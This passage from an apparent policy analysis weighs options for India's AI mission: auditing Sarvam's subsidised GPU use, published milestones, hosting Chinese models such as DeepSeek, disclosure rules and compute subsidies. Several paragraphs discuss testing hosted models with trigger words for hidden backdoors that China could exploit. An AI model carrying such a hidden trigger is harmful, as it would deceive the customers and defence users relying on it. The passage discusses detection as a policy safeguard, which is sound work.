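| Disclosure of model origin and tests | About ₹320,000 in output tokens to test all eight models once, plus staff | Part of the worry about hidden behaviour and political slant | Dependence on future Chinese releases |
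| Limits by country of origin | Perhaps ₹44–139 crore a year in lost sales of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The objection to Chinese models | The view that selling any foreign model is a retreat |
| Wider access to computing | About ₹91 crore to give researchers ten times their present subsidy | The charge that policy favours champions | Everything about Token Factory |

The government now relies on delivery targets. These let Sarvam earn money however it likes, but people outside the ministry can't judge whether a builder is on schedule without seeing its milestones. Publishing the milestones would cost very little. The ministry should also choose the targets carefully, because a company can meet a target of a trillion parameters with a poor model. A required score on independent tests in Indian languages would be more useful.

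An audit would check Sarvam's word that none of the GPU-hours the mission paid for went to serving customers. The auditor would compare those hours with the provider's usage logs and Sarvam's own records. Even at ₹1 crore, the audit would cost about 1 per cent of Sarvam's known subsidy. Someone outside the ministry should do it, because the government may own 1–2 per cent of the company.

The government also needs to decide whether companies may use subsidised GPUs to host foreign models. The mission's 40 per cent subsidy covers inference, according to Outlook Business, and Business Standard reported in July that start-ups can apply for GPUs through the portal. The published rules don't seem to stop an Indian host from applying to run DeepSeek. Allowing this may even be justified, since it would keep data in India more cheaply. Either way, it would be better to decide before a company applies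 than after another backlash.

Disclosure would tell customers who developed a model, which version they are using, who can see their prompts and how the model behaved in tests. At list prices, the output from running CrowdStrike's test, with Indian trigger words, on every text-writing model in the catalogue would cost the ₹320,000 shown in the table. Most of that would be spent on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sarvam would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced a model, which it does every few months. A clean result would show that someone had looked for a backdoor, though it could not rule one out. Upstage's experience suggests that good records can also settle an accusation within days.

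A condition on Sarvam's subsidy would not help customers of other Indian hosts, who need this information just as much. A rule for all hosts, perhaps developed through the delayed consultation, would therefore work better.

Limits on models by country of origin make most sense for defence, where a hidden trigger would be most valuable to China and using a weaker Indian model may be acceptable. They make much less sense for an insurer. If the limit applied only to companies with public support, the insurer could buy access to DeepSeek's model from another Indian host. If it applied to all Indian hosts but not to foreign websites, some customers would send their text directly to DeepSeek, which is the worst outcome for privacy.

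Strict conditions can also drive away the companies the government most wants. The Core's *IndiaAI's RegTech Challenge* criticises the terms of another of the mission's schemes, under which a start-up must keep sharing improvements to its product with its partner institution even after the two-year contract ends. The mission's chief executive and the accounting regulator decide some disputes. A company with as much private money as Sarvam can refuse terms like these, so the mission could end up supporting mainly weaker builders that have to accept them because they have no other money.

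It would be unfair to impose new conditions on the support Sarvam has already used. But the ministry is still supporting the trillion-parameter model, and the call, as quoted in Outlook Business, makes any later equity funding subject to "mutual consent and agreement". The ministry could ask for an audit and published milestones in return for new support. Neither would be much of a burden to Sarvam if its founders' statements are true.

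Wider access to computing deserves support whatever happens to Token Factory. The extra ₹91 crore would be less than Sarvam's subsidy, and the mission could cover it from unspent money without taking anything from the builders. Applying would probably have to become easier first.

Replacing the champions altogether is a harder choice. The ₹1,058 crore committed to model builders could instead cover 40 per cent of the cost of two H100s for a year for each of about 10,800 teams, if the teams could pay the rest. They could build tests, security tools and small models for particular languages. But a team with two H100s would need about 50 years to complete the main stage of training Sarvam's two February models, so India would have to pool its computing somewhere if it still wanted its own large models.

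Sahdev would rather spend the money on data than on GPUs for either group, because GPUs lose their value within a few years. He sees India's many languages as its real advantage. A good public collection of Santali speech, for example, would still be useful after today's chips are obsolete, and both Sarvam and a doctoral student could train models on it.
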